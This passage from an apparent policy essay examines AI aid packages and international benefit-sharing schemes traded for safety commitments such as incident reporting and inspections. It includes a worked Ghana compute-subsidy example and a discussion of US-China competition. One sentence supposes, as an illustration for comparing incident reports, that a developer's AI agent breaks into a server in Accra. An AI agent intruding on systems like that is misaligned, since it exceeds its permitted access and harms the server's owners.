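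The United States also has an AI export programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies offer packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The packages must comply with American export controls, which mainly concern who gets the technology.

| Offer | Benefits | Who pays | Members | Safety duty in return |
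| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Fund for AI | Skills, data, compute | Nobody yet | None yet | None settled |
| UN capacity network | Exchange and capacity-building | Contributing countries | More than 20 contributors | None announced |
| WAICO | Training, technical cooperation, matching buyers and suppliers | No published split; China is the host | 38 | None announced |
| Pax Silica | Supply-chain projects and investment | The United States and private investors | 24 signatories | None |
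| AI Opportunity Partnership | Compute, data centres, joint exports | Mostly private investors | 35 | None; support for pro-innovation rules |
| US export programme | Packages of chips, models and services | Buyers, with US loans and guarantees | Open to approved buyers | Export and security controls |

Little American public money has gone into Pax Silica so far. Tanner and colleagues report that its fund is expected to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a system that tracks shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports, which may help Panama's customs officers but will not train anyone to test AI models.

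The United Arab Emirates proposed the closest thing to a safety duty. According to Middle East AI News, its proposed platform would give "verifiable visibility" into where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The platform is meant to reassure the United States that the chips will not reach China, but a safety inspector looking for an undeclared training run would want much the same information.

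### Three designs for an exchange

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, describes how AI powers could provide resources such as compute and data, widen access to finished AI systems, or share part of the money that AI earns. They might do this to strengthen partnerships on AI governance, support development, or give poorer countries more control over their own technology. The paper does not propose treaty terms, so governments would still have to decide what recipients promise and who checks that they comply.

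Some of these benefits could enforce a promise better than others because they are easier to withdraw. A company can monitor the use of a hosted model and cut off a user within minutes. Money is harder to recover once a ministry has spent it, and chips in a national data centre are harder still. Recipients prefer benefits that are hard to withdraw, since a hospital system shouldn't depend on something a donor can cut off overnight.

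The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closer to a contract. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, to share its benefits widely, and to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. National regulators would do most of the compliance checks. The group could withhold chips from non-members that developed AI dangerously, and members that broke the rules would risk losing their benefits.

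Tying benefits to the AI powers' own restraint would address some of the resentment the nuclear treaty caused. But if the United States and its allies decided who qualified, Pakistan could repeat its complaint about gatekeeping, and China would have no reason to withhold its own chips from countries the group had excluded. The donors would also get little in return from a country such as Bolivia, which cannot build a frontier model.

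A third design would have an international agency do the checking. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and audit AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. To turn this into an exchange, members could offer models or technical help to countries that accept inspectors. The agency would report a breach to the other members, who could then suspend the benefits.

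This would be fairer than letting a donor judge its own dispute with a recipient, but only if the agency also inspected the donors. Like the nuclear agency, it would depend for enforcement on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any action against themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of donors offers Ghana half-price use of 1,300 graphics processors in commercial data centres. At $2 an hour each, running them all year would cost $22.8 million, of which the donors would pay $11.4 million. In return, Ghana would report serious AI incidents within 72 hours and let foreign inspectors into its large data centres. All the figures in this example are invented.

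Ghana would probably value the subsidy at less than it costs, because it would not have bought as much compute at full price. Suppose it values the subsidy at $6.5 million a year. The duties cost it $8 million a year: $2 million for an incident office, $1 million for hosting inspections and $5 million in lost business from customers who dislike inspectors. Better knowledge of incidents is worth $2 million to Ghana itself.

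The exchange just meets the participation constraint, since 2 + 6.5 is greater than 8, and Ghana gains $0.5 million a year. If Ghana's participation is worth $12 million a year to the donors, they gain $0.6 million.

Because Ghana lacks staff, the donors could get the same result for less money by funding the incident office and inspections directly instead of offering extra compute, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for the extra costs of compliance. This would cost $3 million. Ghana would then need only 700 subsidised processors to be as well off as before, and the donors' total cost would fall from $11.4 million to about $9.1 million.

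But an offer that barely persuades Ghana to join gives it little reason to comply. If Ghana took the original subsidy and ignored its duties, it would gain $6.5 million in the first year, compared with $0.5 million if it complied. If the donors noticed after a year and ended the deal for good, Ghana would still have gained as much as it would from 13 years of compliance. If they noticed after three months, it would have gained as much as it would from a little over three years. The donors can improve compliance by raising the benefit or by catching breaches sooner, but in this example they have almost no room to raise the benefit.

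Donors could catch Ghana refusing inspections more easily than hiding incidents. They would know at once if Ghana turned an inspector away, but an office that hides incidents sends in the same empty report as an office that has none. Donors could compare Ghana's reports with those of AI developers. If OpenAI reported that its agent had broken into a server in Accra and Ghana's office had reported nothing, somebody should ask why. The comparison would work only if developers also had to report incidents.

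The donors may also default. Once Ghana has passed the laws and hired the staff, the donors can cut the subsidy and probably keep receiving reports for a while. A new government might stop paying to save money, or cut off access over a dispute unrelated to AI. If Ghana thinks there is only an 80% chance that the compute will arrive, the subsidy is worth $5.2 million to it instead of $6.5 million, and it should refuse. The deal makes sense only if Ghana is at least 92% confident. The June order against Anthropic's models makes that confidence harder to justify.

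Governments could reduce both temptations by putting several years' money into an account in advance. A board with equal numbers of donors and recipients could release part of it every three months and decide whether either side had broken the agreement. If Ghana could spend the money with several cloud companies in different countries, a ban by one government would do less damage.

The location of the processors matters too. If Ghana rents processors in Ireland, the donors can easily end the arrangement, but inspectors have nothing new to see in Ghana. If the donors build a data centre near Accra, Ghana gains lasting capacity and inspectors have a site to visit, but the donors lose most of their power to withdraw the benefit. Remote compute therefore suits incident reporting better, while a local data centre makes more sense where inspection is the main aim.

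### Lessons from nuclear and climate aid

Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although the help may not have been the cause. AI aid could also spread dangerous abilities. If each of Ghana's 1,300 processors matched an H100, they would have under 2% of Horinger's capacity, which is far too little to train a frontier model but enough to remove the safeguards from some open-weight models. Training people to test models for hacking skills also teaches them something about hacking.

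Donors can limit this danger by choosing help that is very hard to misuse, such as an incident office or a set of Kiswahili tests. In Geneva, the South Centre asked for help to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", as well as for compute and money. Where a country wants this kind of help, donors may not need to buy a safety commitment separately, because the help itself makes the country safer.

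Late payment is a more likely problem. Rich countries reached their $100 billion climate goal two years late, and the Global Fund for AI has not yet received any money. An AI agreement could delay each duty until the help for it arrives. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, similarly recommend that countries with little capacity take on governance tasks in phases. They also recommend a multilateral channel for financing capacity-building. A shared fund would make each country less dependent on a single donor, though it could still run short if several donors cut their aid budgets at the same time.

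Competition between the United States and China could undermine the conditions. Suppose China gave Ghana 1,300 processors with no safety duties attached, and this halved the value to Ghana of another 1,300. The donors' subsidy would then be worth $3.25 million to Ghana instead of $6.5 million, and would no longer justify the $8 million cost of the duties. The donors would have to offer much more or ask for less. This would happen even if Ghana could accept both offers, as WAICO's assurance about cooperation with others suggests its members could.

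China may not be able to outbid the United States everywhere. Cai and Guan put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude state funding, which is important in China. But China would not need to match an American offer, since a smaller one without conditions might be more attractive. The United States could weaken safety conditions in the same way, because it asks for none through Pax Silica.

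Kazakhstan shows how easily a country can deal with both sides. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and neither the United States nor China seems to have made it choose. In September, it also backed the Finland-Norway Call for mandatory testing of frontier models. It supported this demanding safety text without anyone publicly paying it, but like most of the Call's backers, it gave up little by signing.

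The obvious remedy is for the United States and China to attach the same few conditions, such as incident reporting, to the help they give other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable when they worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could discuss this in the AI dialogue they now have, but each would have to give up a way of winning partners from the other. Many governments would also see it as the two AI powers setting terms for everyone else.

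Cai and Guan propose giving recipients more protection through contract terms that prevent lock-in to one supplier. A health ministry could then move its data and software elsewhere if an American or Chinese company raised its prices or lost permission to serve it. Such terms make help safer to accept but less useful for enforcing safety duties, because a country that can switch suppliers easily has less to fear from losing one.

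### Do poorer countries have anything to bargain with?

Poorer countries could get better terms if they control something the AI powers need, such as minerals. Pax Silica exists partly to secure minerals, which gives the United States a reason to court countries such as Chile and Kazakhstan. At the UN in September, South Africa asked for more of its minerals to be processed at home. Indonesia has shown that such demands can work. It banned nickel ore exports in 2020 and attracted large investments in smelters, mostly from Chinese companies.

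This leverage would be harder to use in talks about AI safety. Chip-making needs fairly small amounts of many minerals, so buyers can often build up stocks or find another mine, while the exporting country loses income immediately. Many mining countries also depend on China to refine their ore. Even a government in a strong position will probably ask for factories, jobs and better prices before it asks for independent tests of frontier models.

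Energy can give a country more direct influence over AI, because a data centre needs a great deal of electricity in one place. A government can set conditions before it approves the power supply. Once the data centre is built, the company has spent money it cannot easily recover. This helps the government, but the company still controls the supply of new chips and the models that run on them.

The Emirati chip-tracking proposal fits this pattern. The United Arab Emirates has abundant energy and tens of billions of dollars, but it still offered the United States more information to help maintain its supply of chips. A poorer country with spare hydroelectric power would probably have to offer at least as much. If it is going to accept inspectors anyway, it could ask for something lasting in return, such as a share of the computing time for its universities.

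Countries with large markets have a different kind of power because companies want access to their customers. India can make safety tests a condition of selling to its government, and a developer would be reluctant to lose a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Barbados does not have this leverage on its own. Cai and Guan similarly distinguish countries such as India and Brazil, which can influence rules, from small island states that depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations.

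They doubt that the Global South will act as a single bloc soon, because its members differ too much in capacity and in whom they depend on. They expect looser cooperation on affordable compute, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. A group of countries might ask for any of these benefits in exchange for safety commitments. The group would still need to agree on which duties to accept, and Argentina and Pakistan, for example, would find that difficult.

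Pooling compute would change the bargaining most. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other members could contribute chips or specialised data. Members would have guaranteed access to the models they built and a say in how to train and control them.

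Developers used to need huge numbers of chips in one place to train a frontier model. Newer methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so a partnership could combine smaller sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the most promising of these methods working at the scale of the largest models. Pooling sites also wouldn't increase the total number of chips, and Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' working AI compute.

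A partnership might gain influence before it trained any models. If the United States believed that Europe, Canada and South Korea could build a good alternative, it would have more reason to offer them reliable access and a role in testing. But a successful partnership would also add another frontier developer to the race, and any safety agreement would have to cover it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first, but think it could avoid some of the commercial pressure on American companies.

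Most low-income countries have too little compute for this to help them. If African researchers and developers pooled the roughly 1,000 processors available to them, they would have about 1% of Horinger's capacity, assuming each processor matched an H100. They could use it to study open-weight models or build tests in African languages, but the AI powers would not fear their competition. Low-income countries could still join a larger partnership by offering land, electricity or language data. They would do best to negotiate their share of the compute before the data centres are built.
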